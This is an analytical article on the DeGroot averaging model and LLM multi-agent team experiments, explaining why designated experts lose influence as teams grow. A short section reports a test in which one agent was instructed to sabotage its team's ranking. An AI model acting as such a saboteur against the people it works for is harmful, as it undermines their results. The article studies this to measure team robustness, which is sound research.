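# Does DeGroot averaging explain why experts lose influence in larger LLM teams?

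## The DeGroot model and the question it is asked to answer

Developers often have several large language models (LLMs) work on one problem as a team, hoping the team will do better than any member could alone. Each member is an agent, meaning a separate running instance of a model with its own instructions and its own copy of the conversation. These teams often do worse than their best-informed member, and the shortfall grows as the team gets larger. One simple explanation comes from the DeGroot model, a mathematical model in which people settle a disagreement by repeatedly averaging their opinions, so each person's opinion counts for less as the group grows.

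The shortfall is most puzzling when the team is told who the expert is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave LLM teams an exercise from organisational psychology in which a crew stranded on the Moon ranks fifteen pieces of equipment by importance for survival. Only one agent, the expert, received the information behind NASA's ranking. A message told the whole team which agent had the most accurate ranking and instructed everyone to start from that ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid "compromising or averaging".

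In one transcript, the team is discussing where to rank a portable heating unit. A non-expert thinks seventh place is reasonable. The expert declines to move the unit up, arguing that the crew is on the light side of the Moon and that spacesuits regulate their own temperature. Another non-expert then says both sides have good arguments and proposes a compromise, perhaps eighth place.

The expert in this experiment is well informed but fallible. Answering alone, it misplaced items by a total of 14.76 positions on average. Teams in which the expert was identified misplaced them by 25.35.

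### What happens in a team discussion

The procedure Pappu and colleagues used is a typical example of what the DeGroot model has to describe. First, each agent answers the question privately. The agents then state their answers to one another in random order and hold four rounds of discussion, with a new random order each round. Every message goes into a shared transcript, which each agent reads in full before speaking. At the end, each agent gives its own final answer, and the team's answer is the majority vote.

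An agent in such a discussion can draw on everybody's current and earlier positions, the arguments for them, and whatever the model learned in training about moon landings. Some experiments give agents less information. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) showed each agent only its own previous response and those of its neighbours in a network, which is much closer to what the DeGroot model assumes.

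### The model

Suppose a team has n agents, and write x_i(t) for the opinion of agent i after t rounds. For now an opinion is a single number, such as the place an agent would give the heating unit. In each round every agent replaces its number with a weighted average of all the agents' current numbers, its own included:

x_i(t+1) = W_i1 x_1(t) + W_i2 x_2(t) + … + W_in x_n(t)

The weight W_ij is the share of agent i's new opinion that comes from agent j. No weight is negative, and the weights that any one agent hands out sum to 1. W_ii is the agent's self-weight, the share it keeps for its own previous opinion. If the weights go into a table with one row per agent, the weight matrix W, the whole model fits on one line:

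x(t+1) = W x(t)

The weights stay the same from round to round, so after t rounds the opinions are W^t x(0), where x(0) is the list of the agents' initial opinions.

Whether the agents end up agreeing depends only on who gives weight to whom. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) gives a condition that one can check by eye. If, for every pair of agents, both give some weight to a common agent (who may be one of the pair), the team approaches consensus from every starting point. The exact condition is slightly weaker because it also counts indirect influence, as when A listens to B and B listens to C. In matrix terms, some power of W must meet the first condition.

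Two simple patterns of influence can prevent consensus in the DeGroot model. A team can split into blocs that ignore each other, and each bloc may then reach its own agreement. Or two agents can each adopt the other's opinion completely, and so swap opinions forever. Neither happens in an open discussion where every agent gives every other agent at least a little weight. The model then guarantees consensus, and the only remaining question is what opinion the team will settle on.

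For that one needs the influence weights, a list π = (π_1, …, π_n) of non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and satisfy

πW = π

When the consensus condition holds there is exactly one such list, and the final opinion of every agent is

π_1 x_1(0) + π_2 x_2(0) + … + π_n x_n(0)

The sum of the agents' opinions weighted by their influence, πx(t), stays the same in every round of averaging, because πx(t+1) = πWx(t) = πx(t). Once all agents hold the same opinion c, this sum equals c, since the influence weights sum to 1. The sum still has its initial value, so c = πx(0).

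An influence weight is therefore the share of the group's final opinion that traces back to one agent's initial opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, call it the agent's social power. (Yazici and colleagues use the transpose of the matrix, so its columns sum to 1 and the condition becomes Aπ = π.) For a single agent j, the condition is that π_j equals the sum of π_i W_ij over all agents i. So an agent has influence to the extent that others give it weight, and weight from an influential agent counts for more. The number of interest here is π_E, the expert's influence weight.

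### Three agents and a heating unit

Take an invented team of one expert and two non-experts, A and B. The expert would put the heating unit in 12th place, which is correct. A would put it 6th and B 3rd. The expert is fairly sure of itself and keeps a self-weight of 0.8. Each non-expert gives the expert as much weight as it gives itself:

| | Weight on the expert | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
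| Expert | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the first round the expert moves to 0.8 × 12 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 10.5. A moves to 0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, and B to 0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. Feeding these numbers back in gives the next round, and so on:

| | Expert | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Round 1 | 10.5 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
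| Round 2 | 9.9 | 8.76 | 8.64 |
| Round 3 | 9.66 | 9.19 | 9.17 |
| Limit | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The limit follows from πW = π. For the expert, this gives π_E = 0.8π_E + 0.4(1 − π_E), because the two non-experts hold the remaining influence and each gives the expert a weight of 0.4. The solution is π_E = 2/3. The weights are symmetric in A and B, so each has influence 1/6, and the final opinion is 2/3 × 12 + 1/6 × 6 + 1/6 × 3 = 9.5.

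This is better than the plain average of the three starting opinions, which is 7. But it is two and a half places worse than the expert's starting opinion, even though the expert had twice as much influence as the other two combined.

The loss depends heavily on the expert's own row. Suppose the expert instead has a self-weight of 0.4 and gives each colleague 0.3. Then π_E drops from 2/3 to 0.4 and the team settles at 7.5, even though the non-experts' weights have not changed. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) gives the general rule. If the proportions in which each agent divides its remaining weight among the others are fixed, an agent's influence relative to theirs grows as 1/(1 − z), where z is its self-weight.

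At the extreme, the expert gives no weight to anyone else's opinion. Como and colleagues call such an agent stubborn, and if a connected team has only one, everyone else converges to its opinion. In the example, with a stubborn expert at 12, both non-experts are already at about 11 after four rounds.

The Moon transcript is a slightly awkward fit for DeGroot averaging. The expert held firm, and a non-expert proposed a middle position anyway. In the model, if the expert never moves, a middle position can only be a step towards the expert's view. A defender of the model therefore has to say that the discussion ended too early or that the expert gave way at some other point, or else change the model.

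### Origins and variants

J. R. P. French proposed an early version of the model in 1956 to explain findings about influence in groups, and Frank Harary analysed its mathematics in 1959. The statistician Morris DeGroot gave it its general form in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), which describes a committee whose members each hold a probability distribution for some unknown quantity and want to agree on a common one. He noted that the method also works when each member gives only a single best estimate. The philosopher Keith Lehrer developed similar ideas from 1975 on, and many authors now call it the French–DeGroot model.

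The model's origins affect how much we should expect from it. French wanted to describe what groups do, while the committee version is at least as much a procedure that sensible experts might follow. Its usual example is a panel on which everyone knows something. Hegselmann and Krause, for instance, mention experts whom the UN asks to merge their estimates of the world's population. Giving everyone some weight is a good idea on such a panel, but it can work badly in a team with one expert and several agents who know much less.

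Two variants will come up again. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a permanent pull on each agent back towards its own initial opinion. Agent i gives a fixed share g_i of its new opinion to the opinion it started with, and forms the rest by DeGroot averaging:

x_i(t+1) = g_i x_i(0) + (1 − g_i)[W_i1 x_1(t) + … + W_in x_n(t)]

When every g_i is zero, this is the DeGroot model. Otherwise, the process can end in either consensus or a stable pattern of disagreement (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1997). This variant fits the transcript better. If the stubborn expert stays at 12 and A and B each put a quarter of their weight on their starting positions, A and B settle at about 9.0 and 8.2, and further rounds don't bring them closer to the expert.

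In bounded-confidence models, agents consider only opinions that are already close to their own. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, traces the idea to independent work by Krause and Hegselmann and by Deffuant and colleagues. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, an agent takes the plain average of all opinions within a fixed distance of its own. If that distance is four places, A and B meet at 4.5 and never take the expert's opinion into account, so a majority vote would choose the answer of the two agents who know least.

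### What the model assumes

To apply the DeGroot model to LLM agents one has to accept four things about them, and each is open to test.

The first assumption is that opinions are numbers, which Hegselmann and Krause say they make for simplicity. It does little harm with rankings, which can be averaged item by item, and they note that some of their results carry over to opinions made up of several numbers. Multiple-choice questions are harder, because answer B does not lie halfway between A and C. Each agent could instead hold a probability for every option, as in DeGroot's 1974 committee, since probabilities can be averaged. But agents in a discussion mostly state an answer and argue for it, so someone has to infer the probabilities. Free text is harder still. Yazici and colleagues used a second language model to score each message for or against the topic on a scale from −3 to 3.

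The model also assumes that the weights are fixed. People in an argument often dig in, which amounts to raising their self-weight over time. Hegselmann and Krause work through a case with two agents, one of whom never moves. If the second agent gives the first a weight of 1/t in round t, starting from round 2, it hardens steadily but still converges to the first agent's position. If the weight is 1/t² instead, the second agent converges to a point only halfway there. Weights that shrink fast enough can therefore prevent the consensus that the basic model guarantees.

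The DeGroot model assumes that updating is linear. A colleague's opinion that lies twice as far from an agent's own moves the agent twice as far, and nothing else about the opinion matters. An agent violates this assumption if it ignores outliers, or if it splits the difference over small disagreements but adopts the other view outright when it meets a convincing argument.

Finally, the DeGroot model assumes that nothing enters the discussion except the initial opinions. It excludes arguments that give everybody a new idea, and it excludes drift, meaning a change of opinion that comes from a language model's own leanings rather than from its peers. This assumption is easy to check because an average can never leave the convex hull of the opinions that go into it, which for opinions on one scale is the range between the lowest and the highest. A DeGroot team that starts between 3 and 12 can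 never arrive at 14. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that the two variants obey the same bound and reports that some families of language models break it.

### Three separate questions

The explanation combines three claims: larger teams average over more opinions, this averaging reduces the expert's influence, and the reduced influence makes the team perform worse. Evidence for one claim need not support the others.

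Rising error in larger teams does not establish that the expert's influence falls. Experimenters such as Pappu and colleagues mainly measure how far the team's final answer is from the truth, and π_E cannot be worked out from that distance. If an invented team like the one above finishes at 9.5, the expert's influence may have been 2/3, or the non-experts may have been drifting upwards anyway while the expert had hardly any influence.

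Even if the expert's influence does fall in larger teams, averaging may not be the reason. The expert would also lose influence if agents sided with the most common answer, which involves no averaging. Favouring the DeGroot model over such explanations requires evidence about how individual agents revise their opinions, and whether the resulting weights predict the team's final opinion.

Whether a smaller π_E makes a team less accurate depends on what kind of errors the non-experts make. In the example, the expert's loss of influence hurt accuracy because both non-experts erred in the same direction. If A had said 9 and B had said 15, their errors would have cancelled and the team would have settled on 12, with the expert's influence still at 2/3. Como and colleagues consider the general case where every agent starts from the truth plus an independent error. The expected squared error of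 the final opinion is then the sum of π_i²σ_i², where σ_i² is the variance of agent i's error. Under these conditions, giving the expert all the influence is not the best policy, because including a colleague's noisy but independent estimate can reduce the expected error.

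## What the LLM team experiments measured

The main evidence that LLM teams fall further behind their expert as they grow comes from a study that Pappu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The study includes two sets of experiments. In the first, teams did ranking exercises like the Moon one. In the second, teams of different commercial models answered benchmark questions, and a model that got a question right counted as the expert for that question. Only the first set varied team size, so it matters more here.

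### Three ranking exercises

The experiments used two other tasks besides the Moon exercise. In Lost at Sea, the survivors of a yacht fire rank fifteen items, and the US Coast Guard's ranking is the answer key. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates for a student election. All the agents see facts that point to the wrong ranking, and only the expert has the additional facts that correct it.

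Pappu and colleagues scored a ranking by counting how many places each item is from its correct position and adding up the counts, so a perfect ranking scores 0. With fifteen items, a random order scores about 75 on average and the worst possible order scores 112. With four candidates, those figures are 5 and 8. The Moon teams' error of 25.35 means that items were on average 1.7 places out, compared with about one place for the expert. The teams did far better than random, but much less well than the expert's ranking, which was already available to them.

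The agents were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024. A standard team had four members, either all Haiku, all GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. In the uniform teams, the expert and the non-experts were the same model, so the expert differed only in the information in its prompt. Each condition had thirty runs, ten for each of the three line-ups.

The experiments had four conditions. In the first, no agent had special information, which showed what the models already knew about lunar survival. In the second, one agent had the expert information, but the team did not know which one. In the third, the team knew who the expert was. In the fourth, the expert answered alone.

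The synergy gap is the difference between the team's performance and that of its best member. For these exercises it is

synergy gap = team error − expert error

and dividing by the expert's error gives the relative synergy gap. A team with no gap has what organisational psychologists call strong synergy. Beating only the average member counts as weak synergy.

| Exercise | Team, expert unknown | Expert alone | Team, expert known | Expert alone |
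|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Survival | 25.08 | 15.03 | 25.35 | 14.76 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.83 | 21.38 | 30.59 | 20.00 |
| Student Body President | 6.13 | 2.60 | 4.57 | 2.53 |

(The expert's score differs slightly between conditions because these are separate runs. For the student election, the published gaps of 2.64 and 1.82 are smaller than the differences between the published averages, so those figures need some caution.)

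Pappu and colleagues use the two team columns to divide the shortfall into two parts. If a team improves when it learns who the expert is, part of its shortfall came from failing to identify the expert. The remaining gap comes from failing to use the expert. Learning the expert's identity made no difference in the Moon survival exercise, and it reduced an error of 32 by about one point in the sea survival exercise. Pappu and colleagues conclude that using expertise is the main bottleneck. This is clearly right for the two survival exercises but less clear for the student election, where identification accounts for about two fifths of the shortfall.

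The teams consistently matched or beat their average member. This is weaker evidence of good teamwork than it sounds, because giving every member's answer equal weight in an average would guarantee the same result. The error of an average can never be larger than the average of the errors.

In another version of each exercise, the experimenters divided the expert information among all the agents. The gaps were mostly large here too, with a team error of about 30 in the Moon exercise. But these gaps compare the team with a single agent that had all the information, and no agent on the team had all of it. They therefore measure how badly a team pools scattered facts and provide little evidence about an expert losing influence.

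### Is discussion itself the problem?

Pappu and colleagues tested whether teams do worse than their expert just because four agents talking for four rounds produce a long, muddled transcript. They gave the expert information to every member of a Moon team. The team's error was 16.22, only about a point and a half worse than the lone expert's 14.76. When only one of the four members had the information, the team did more than ten points worse than the expert. Most of the loss in a four-agent team therefore depends on having members who know less.

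Four agents with the same information have little to disagree about, however, so the control shows only that discussion does little harm to the score when everybody starts from roughly the same place. Settling a real disagreement might worsen the score for reasons that have nothing to do with averaging. Pappu and colleagues also ran the control only with four agents, so we don't know whether eight fully informed agents would still score around 16. That comparison would be the most useful one for explaining the size effect.

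### The effect of team size

To test the effect of team size, Pappu and colleagues ran the three exercises with teams of two, four and eight agents, always with one expert and four rounds. They correlated team size with the synergy gap across runs. A positive correlation means larger teams fell further behind their expert.

| Exercise | Expert unknown | Expert known |
|---|---|---|
| Moon Survival | 0.45 | 0.59 |
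| Lost at Sea | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Student Body President | 0.32 | 0.56 |

All six correlations are statistically significant, and the upward trend on the Moon appears in all three line-ups of models. This basic evidence for expert dilution is fairly solid, though limited. The effect appeared in three different exercises, and knowing the expert's identity did not remove it.

Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation between runs that a straight-line effect of team size accounts for, which ranges from about 10% to 35%. We cannot tell from the correlations how many points of error an extra member adds, or whether the gap keeps growing or flattens out after the first few additions. A mathematical model of dilution ought to predict the shape of that change, but three team sizes provide very little data for testing the prediction.

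Because each team had exactly one expert, the share of non-experts rose from a half to seven eighths as teams grew from two to eight members. Discussions also got longer. After the opening statements, a pair exchanged eight messages over four rounds and a team of eight exchanged 32, but the expert wrote only four in either case. The expert's share of the votes, of the messages and of the starting opinions all fell together, so the size test cannot show which of them mattered.

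Pappu and colleagues offer two hypotheses to explain the result. One is "compromise pressure", the idea that each additional member moves the team away from the expert's view and towards the middle. The other is the difficulty of coordinating a larger group, which the section on other explanations discusses.

In their abstract, however, Pappu and colleagues write that the tendency towards compromise itself "increases with team size". None of their figures shows this. Their plots against team size show error or the synergy gap, and they counted compromises only in transcripts from teams of four. Agents in larger teams may well compromise more often, but this is an inference from the rising error.

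### Counting compromises

The transcript analysis covers about thirty conversations for each exercise, all from teams that knew who their expert was. Pappu and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label the messages in which an expert and a non-expert disagreed. Labels for non-experts' messages included epistemic deference (adopting the expert's view because of its authority) and integrative compromise (proposing a middle position), while those for experts' messages included holding firm and giving way. Two people checked fifty of the conversations and agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

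The number of labels of each kind was then correlated with the synergy gap. In this table, a positive number means that more of the behaviour went with worse team performance, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Behaviour | Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers | −0.44* | −0.06 | −0.68* |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55* | 0.18 | 0.69* |
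| Expert holds firm | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57* |
| Expert gives way | 0.58* | 0.16 | 0.61* |

In two of the exercises, the pattern is what we would expect if compromise explained the experts' loss of influence. In the sea exercise, no relationship is significant, and the correlation for experts who hold firm has the opposite sign. That exercise therefore offers almost no support for the proposed mechanism, even though it has one of the clearer size effects (0.42 to 0.46).

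In the last row, an expert giving way is associated with a larger gap about as reliably as a non-expert proposing a compromise. In one Lost at Sea transcript, a non-expert argues that a small transistor radio has no immediate survival value, and the expert agrees and moves it from 4th place to 6th. Pappu and colleagues describe this behaviour in an appendix as productive responsiveness, but their own correlations suggest that it hurts performance. The behaviour also fits the three-agent example in the previous section, where the expert lost much of its influence just by listening more.

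These counts can only loosely tell us whether agents average. A label records that an agent proposed a middle position but not where in the middle, so moving an item one place towards the expert counts the same as moving it five. The definition of deference requires yielding solely because of the expert's status, so it excludes a non-expert who changes its mind because the expert's argument is convincing. The initial distance between the non-experts and the expert is also a confounder. When they start far apart, there is more to compromise about and more initial error, so compromise and error could rise together even if the compromises did no harm.

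### Telling the team to copy the expert

Suppressing compromise is a better test of whether it causes the shortfall. The standard instructions already told agents to start from the expert's ranking and avoid averaging. For the conference version, Pappu and colleagues went further and used GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the results the prompt produces.

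The long and fairly strict prompt that GEPA found for the Moon exercise describes copying the expert's exact ranking as the safest strategy. An agent may propose moving an item only if it can explain how the expert's placement would reduce the crew's chances of survival. Other agents must then look for flaws in the proposal, and if they still disagree, the team must keep the expert's placement. The team must also keep the expert's position when two alternatives have similar support, instead of choosing a compromise.

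With this prompt, the team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, while the expert alone had an error of 13.6. The change of wording cut the gap between team and expert by two thirds, from 9.6 points to 3.2. These models can evidently follow an expert, and instructions can shift their default tendency to compromise with one. This is the study's best evidence that how agents treat the expert's opinion affects the result. It is not evidence for averaging in particular, because an instruction to copy the expert would also help a team that had been siding with the majority.

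It isn't much of a practical remedy either, because anyone who knows which agent to copy can ask that agent directly, without a team discussion. The method also didn't help on two of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, where GEPA found nothing better than the original one-sentence announcement of who the expert was.

Pappu and colleagues suspect that the default comes from training models to be agreeable, but they acknowledge that they have not tested this by comparing their models with versions that lack this training.

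### The saboteur

Pappu and colleagues also tested whether teams weaken bad advice as they do good advice. They gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team perform badly. The other agents had no special information. The saboteur did little damage on both survival exercises and across different team sizes. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the tendency to compromise, which limits an expert's influence, also protects a team from a malicious member.

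With only three runs per condition, the test would detect only fairly large effects. The saboteur's task was also hard, because the worst Moon ranking puts the oxygen last, and the other agents could identify that as absurd from basic facts about space, without relying on consensus.

A harmless saboteur is compatible with averaging as well as with agents ignoring nonsense, because an extreme opinion need not change a ranking made by averaging. Suppose the honest agents agree on a ranking and the saboteur reverses it, so that an item in place r goes to place 16 − r. If the saboteur has a share w of the influence, the item's average position is (1 − w)r + w(16 − r), or (1 − 2w)r + 16w. This increases with r as long as w is below one half, so sorting the items by average position gives back the honest ranking. Real agents don't start in perfect agreement, so they would have less protection.

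### How the team gave its answer

The two versions of the paper describe the last step of the procedure differently. In the conference version, every agent gives a final answer and the majority decides. In the preprint of February 2026, one agent chosen at random states what it believes to be the team's consensus. Yet both versions report the same results for the ranking exercises, to two decimal places.

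Both versions presumably report the same runs. If every team ended in complete agreement, the two rules would give the same answer and the difference between them would not matter. Otherwise, one of the two descriptions is wrong.

This matters because the two rules treat an unresolved disagreement very differently. Take an invented case in which nobody changes its mind during the discussion. The expert's ranking has an error of 15, and all the non-experts share a ranking with an error of 30. If a random agent answers and simply gives its own view, the expected error is 22.5 in a team of two, 26.3 in a team of four and 28.1 in a team of eight. That looks just like expert dilution, but no agent has influenced any other. The expert is merely less likely to be picked. Under a majority vote, the error would be 30 in the teams of four and eight alike, and the team of two would have a tie. (Asking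 the random agent for the team's consensus, as the preprint describes, should weaken the effect without necessarily removing it.)

When a team decides by majority vote, the outcome depends on how the vote treats near matches, because two rankings of fifteen items can be nearly identical without matching exactly. A test of the DeGroot model should therefore use each agent's final opinion rather than the team's official answer.

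Pappu and colleagues fit no averaging model to their data and did not estimate the expert's influence weight, π_E, for any team size. They could have tried, because every agent gave a private ranking before the discussion. One could check, item by item, how closely the final positions follow the expert's initial positions and how closely they follow everyone else's. The error score is not a substitute for this comparison, because an item ranked three places too high adds the same error as one ranked three places too low.

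### The benchmark questions

The second set of experiments used much stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in mixed teams of four. Pappu and colleagues deliberately chose team members of unequal ability. The teams answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks: MMLU Pro (multiple-choice questions), GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields).

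In the conference version, the relative synergy gaps on these benchmarks run from 6.3% to 41.1%. They measure how far teams fall short of an oracle that looks at the members' individual answers to each question and picks a correct one whenever there is one. No single member performs that well, because different models get different questions right. Teams that knew who the expert was outperformed the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

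That comparison in turn favours the teams. The experimenters used the answer key to choose the expert for each question, so the agent they named usually had the correct answer. A team that copied that agent every time would have matched the oracle. In the preprint, whose benchmark figures differ somewhat, teams answered 29% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly when they did not know the expert and 35% when they did, while the oracle scored 46.5%. The preprint's headline range of 8% to 38% is the gap between the oracle and teams that did not know the expert. For teams that did, the same table implies gaps of about 4% to 25%.

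The oracle is a particularly misleading baseline for studying team size because it improves as members are added, even if they never talk. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 open-weight models in teams of up to 30 copies. On a benchmark of school mathematics, a single agent answered 34.3% of questions correctly on average, but at least one of 30 independent agents had the right answer 54.4% of the time. Voting among the agents captured almost none of this potential gain. Measured against the oracle, such a team seems to waste more expertise as it grows, even though no expert has lost influence. The size test by Pappu and colleagues avoids this problem because it always compares the team with one particular agent.

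### Results with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the size test with a known expert and newer models. Several papers from the second half of 2026 report experiments similar enough to show which parts of the result might generalise.

The closest experiment is in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three agents, built from Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, discussed a classic logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents did not know who was right. When exactly one member started with the correct answer, the group's average final score was below that member's initial score in 46% to 51% of runs. In the remaining runs, all three members must have finished with the right answer, because the correct member started with full marks. A lone correct agent therefore persuaded the others about half the time, considerably more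 often than the Moon results might suggest. Human groups in the same position scored below their correct member more often, in 53% to 79% of cases, though there were fewer than a hundred such groups.

Over all starting positions, a group's final average minus its best member's initial score ranged from −0.08 to +0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the models. Three copies of Qwen3-14B beat their best initial member on average. In a thousand further runs with GPT-5, the difference was about −0.01, but GPT-5 does so well on these puzzles by itself that its groups had hardly any room to fall below their best member.

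On questions with a right or wrong answer, the conclusion again depends on the baseline. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of organising teams of three models on eight benchmarks. Ordinary debate equalled or beat the team's best member on all eight but always fell short of the oracle. Teams that had worked out their own roles and procedures on practice problems did much better, scoring 66.7% on the five mathematics and physics benchmarks, compared with 59.0% for the oracle and 48.8% for the best member. They could beat the oracle because members repaired one another's partial solutions and reached answers that none of them had found alone. The result doesn't contradict the Moon experiments, since these teams had no designated expert and their size never changed, but it does show that models can discuss a problem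 without holding back their best member.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, studied debates between models of unequal ability. In all five settings, the majority's answer never became more accurate than the most influential member at its best, even though other members had correct answers the panel could have used.

Discussion among newer small models can clearly beat equal averaging on numerical estimates. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite estimate the number of small disks in a jar. The squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.195 for the average of the three opening estimates and 0.164 for the consensus the models reached through discussion. This result rules out the simplest averaging explanation, in which every member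 always has equal influence, but a DeGroot model with unequal weights could still produce it.

Only Fortuna and Bertalanič varied team size over a wide range. When they let agents read their teammates' answers and revise their own, accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark rose about as much with 29 teammates (26.6 points) as with one (26.5 points). Much of that gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering again, because the first round asked for the answer before the explanation. The teams consisted of copies of one model with identical information, so they included no expert who could lose influence as the team grew.

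## How the expert's influence depends on team size in the model

In the DeGroot model, adding members to a team doesn't necessarily reduce the expert's influence. Each agent's weights sum to 1, so an agent that listens to a new member must give less weight to someone already on the team, but the model doesn't specify who. If the non-experts take this weight from one another, the expert can have as much influence in a team of eight as in a pair.

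### A formula without team size in it

Take a team of N agents, one of them the expert. Let d be the weight that each non-expert gives the expert. Let e be the total weight that the expert gives to all the non-experts together, so that the expert's self-weight is 1 − e. For the expert, the condition πW = π then has the same form as in the example with the heating unit:

π_E = (1 − e)π_E + d(1 − π_E)

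Solving for π_E gives

π_E = d/(d + e)

This formula does not include team size or how the non-experts divide the rest of their weight. How much they listen to each other doesn't matter, because any weight one non-expert gives another stays among the non-experts. The expert's influence divided by everyone else's combined influence is therefore d/e. In the heating-unit example, d was 0.4 and e was 0.2, so the ratio was 2.

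If the non-experts give the expert different weights, d becomes the average of those weights, with each non-expert counted according to its own influence. One colleague whom everybody follows can then raise the expert's influence more than several whom nobody follows. Golub (2025) similarly notes in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* that, in networks generally, a single link from a highly central member can be enough to make someone influential.

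To predict the effect of team size, then, one has to say how d and e change as N grows.

### When newcomers take weight from the expert

The simplest assumption is that each team member gives every member, including itself, the same weight, 1/N. Then d = 1/N and e = (N − 1)/N. These add up to 1, so the expert's influence is 1/N, which is 0.50 in a pair, 0.25 in a team of four and 0.125 in a team of eight.

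Suppose instead that everyone, the expert included, counts the expert's opinion k times as much as any other member's. The weights in each row are then in the proportions k, 1, 1, …, 1. Dividing by their sum gives d = k/(k + N − 1) and e = (N − 1)/(k + N − 1), and so

π_E = k/(k + N − 1)

With k = 3, the expert's influence is 0.75, 0.50 and 0.30 in teams of two, four and eight. Each new member reduces every existing member's influence by the same proportion, so the expert, who has the most influence, loses the most.

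Extra respect for the expert therefore delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. The ratio of the expert's influence to its colleagues' combined influence is k/(N − 1), so for any k it is seven times smaller in a team of eight than in a pair. To hold half the influence in a team of eight, the expert must count seven times as much as any one colleague.

The same curve can arise in a team that has no idea who the expert is. Let all agents divide their remaining weight equally among their colleagues, and let the expert differ only in being surer of itself. If its self-weight is z_E and each non-expert's is z_N, then e = 1 − z_E and d = (1 − z_N)/(N − 1). Putting these into the formula gives k/(k + N − 1) again, now with

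k = (1 − z_N)/(1 − z_E)

This is a special case of the self-weight rule from Como and colleagues, under which π_i is proportional to 1/(1 − W_ii) when everyone shares their remaining weight equally. An expert with a self-weight of 0.8 among teammates with 0.4 has k = 0.6/0.2 = 3, so it has the same influence as an expert whom everyone counts three times. An expert's long-run influence alone therefore cannot show whether its teammates gave it more weight or it gave more weight to itself.

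A high self-weight does fairly little to protect the expert's influence in a large team. If the non-experts have a self-weight of 0.4, the expert needs 0.4 to hold half the influence in a pair, 0.8 in a team of four and about 0.91 in a team of eight. Yazici and colleagues told each of their agents to keep a self-weight of either 80% or 60% and to share the rest equally among its neighbours. For a single 80% agent among 60% agents, k is 2. If all twenty agents in such a network could hear one another, the model would give the 80% agent an influence of 2/21, a little under 10%, and each of the others a little under 5%.

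### When the expert keeps its influence

If each non-expert gives the expert the same share d regardless of team size, and the expert gives the others the same total share e, then the expert's influence is d/(d + e) in a team of any size. When newcomers join, the non-experts reduce only the weight they give themselves and each other, and the expert reduces only the weight given to each colleague.

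Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, describe a network with this property. A leader gives itself a weight of 1 − δ and divides δ equally among the followers. Each follower gives the leader a weight of 1 − ε and itself ε. The leader's influence is (1 − ε)/(1 − ε + δ), which is the formula above with d = 1 − ε and e = δ. They add that the leader keeps its influence even if d shrinks towards zero as the network grows, as long as e shrinks at least as fast.

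Golub and Jackson present this as bad news. Their agents all start with independent, unbiased estimates, none of them arbitrarily accurate, and a large crowd then finds the truth only if its most influential member's influence goes to zero. What looks like a failure in a team with one expert is exactly what their crowd needs. (The next section considers when losing the expert's influence costs accuracy.)

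Their example applies more generally than it seems to. The total weight e that the expert gives to others is at most 1, so if every non-expert gives the expert at least d, the expert's influence is at least d/(1 + d), regardless of team size or how open-minded the expert is. With d = 0.1, this minimum is about 0.09, which is small for a pair but well above the 0.01 that equal weights would give in a team of a hundred. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) describes how a network might grow this way, with each newcomer giving a constant fraction of its links to one agent, who becomes excessively influential.

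The weight on the expert can also be indirect. Golub calls a group prominent if, for some fixed share ε and a network of any size, everyone outside the group gives it a weight of at least ε after some number of rounds. A single expert avoids dilution if and only if the expert is prominent. The table of weights after t rounds, W^t, has the same influence weights as W, so the floor applies to it too, and a prominent expert always has an influence of at least ε/(1 + ε). Conversely, if an expert's influence stays above a fixed level, everyone eventually gives the expert nearly that much weight.

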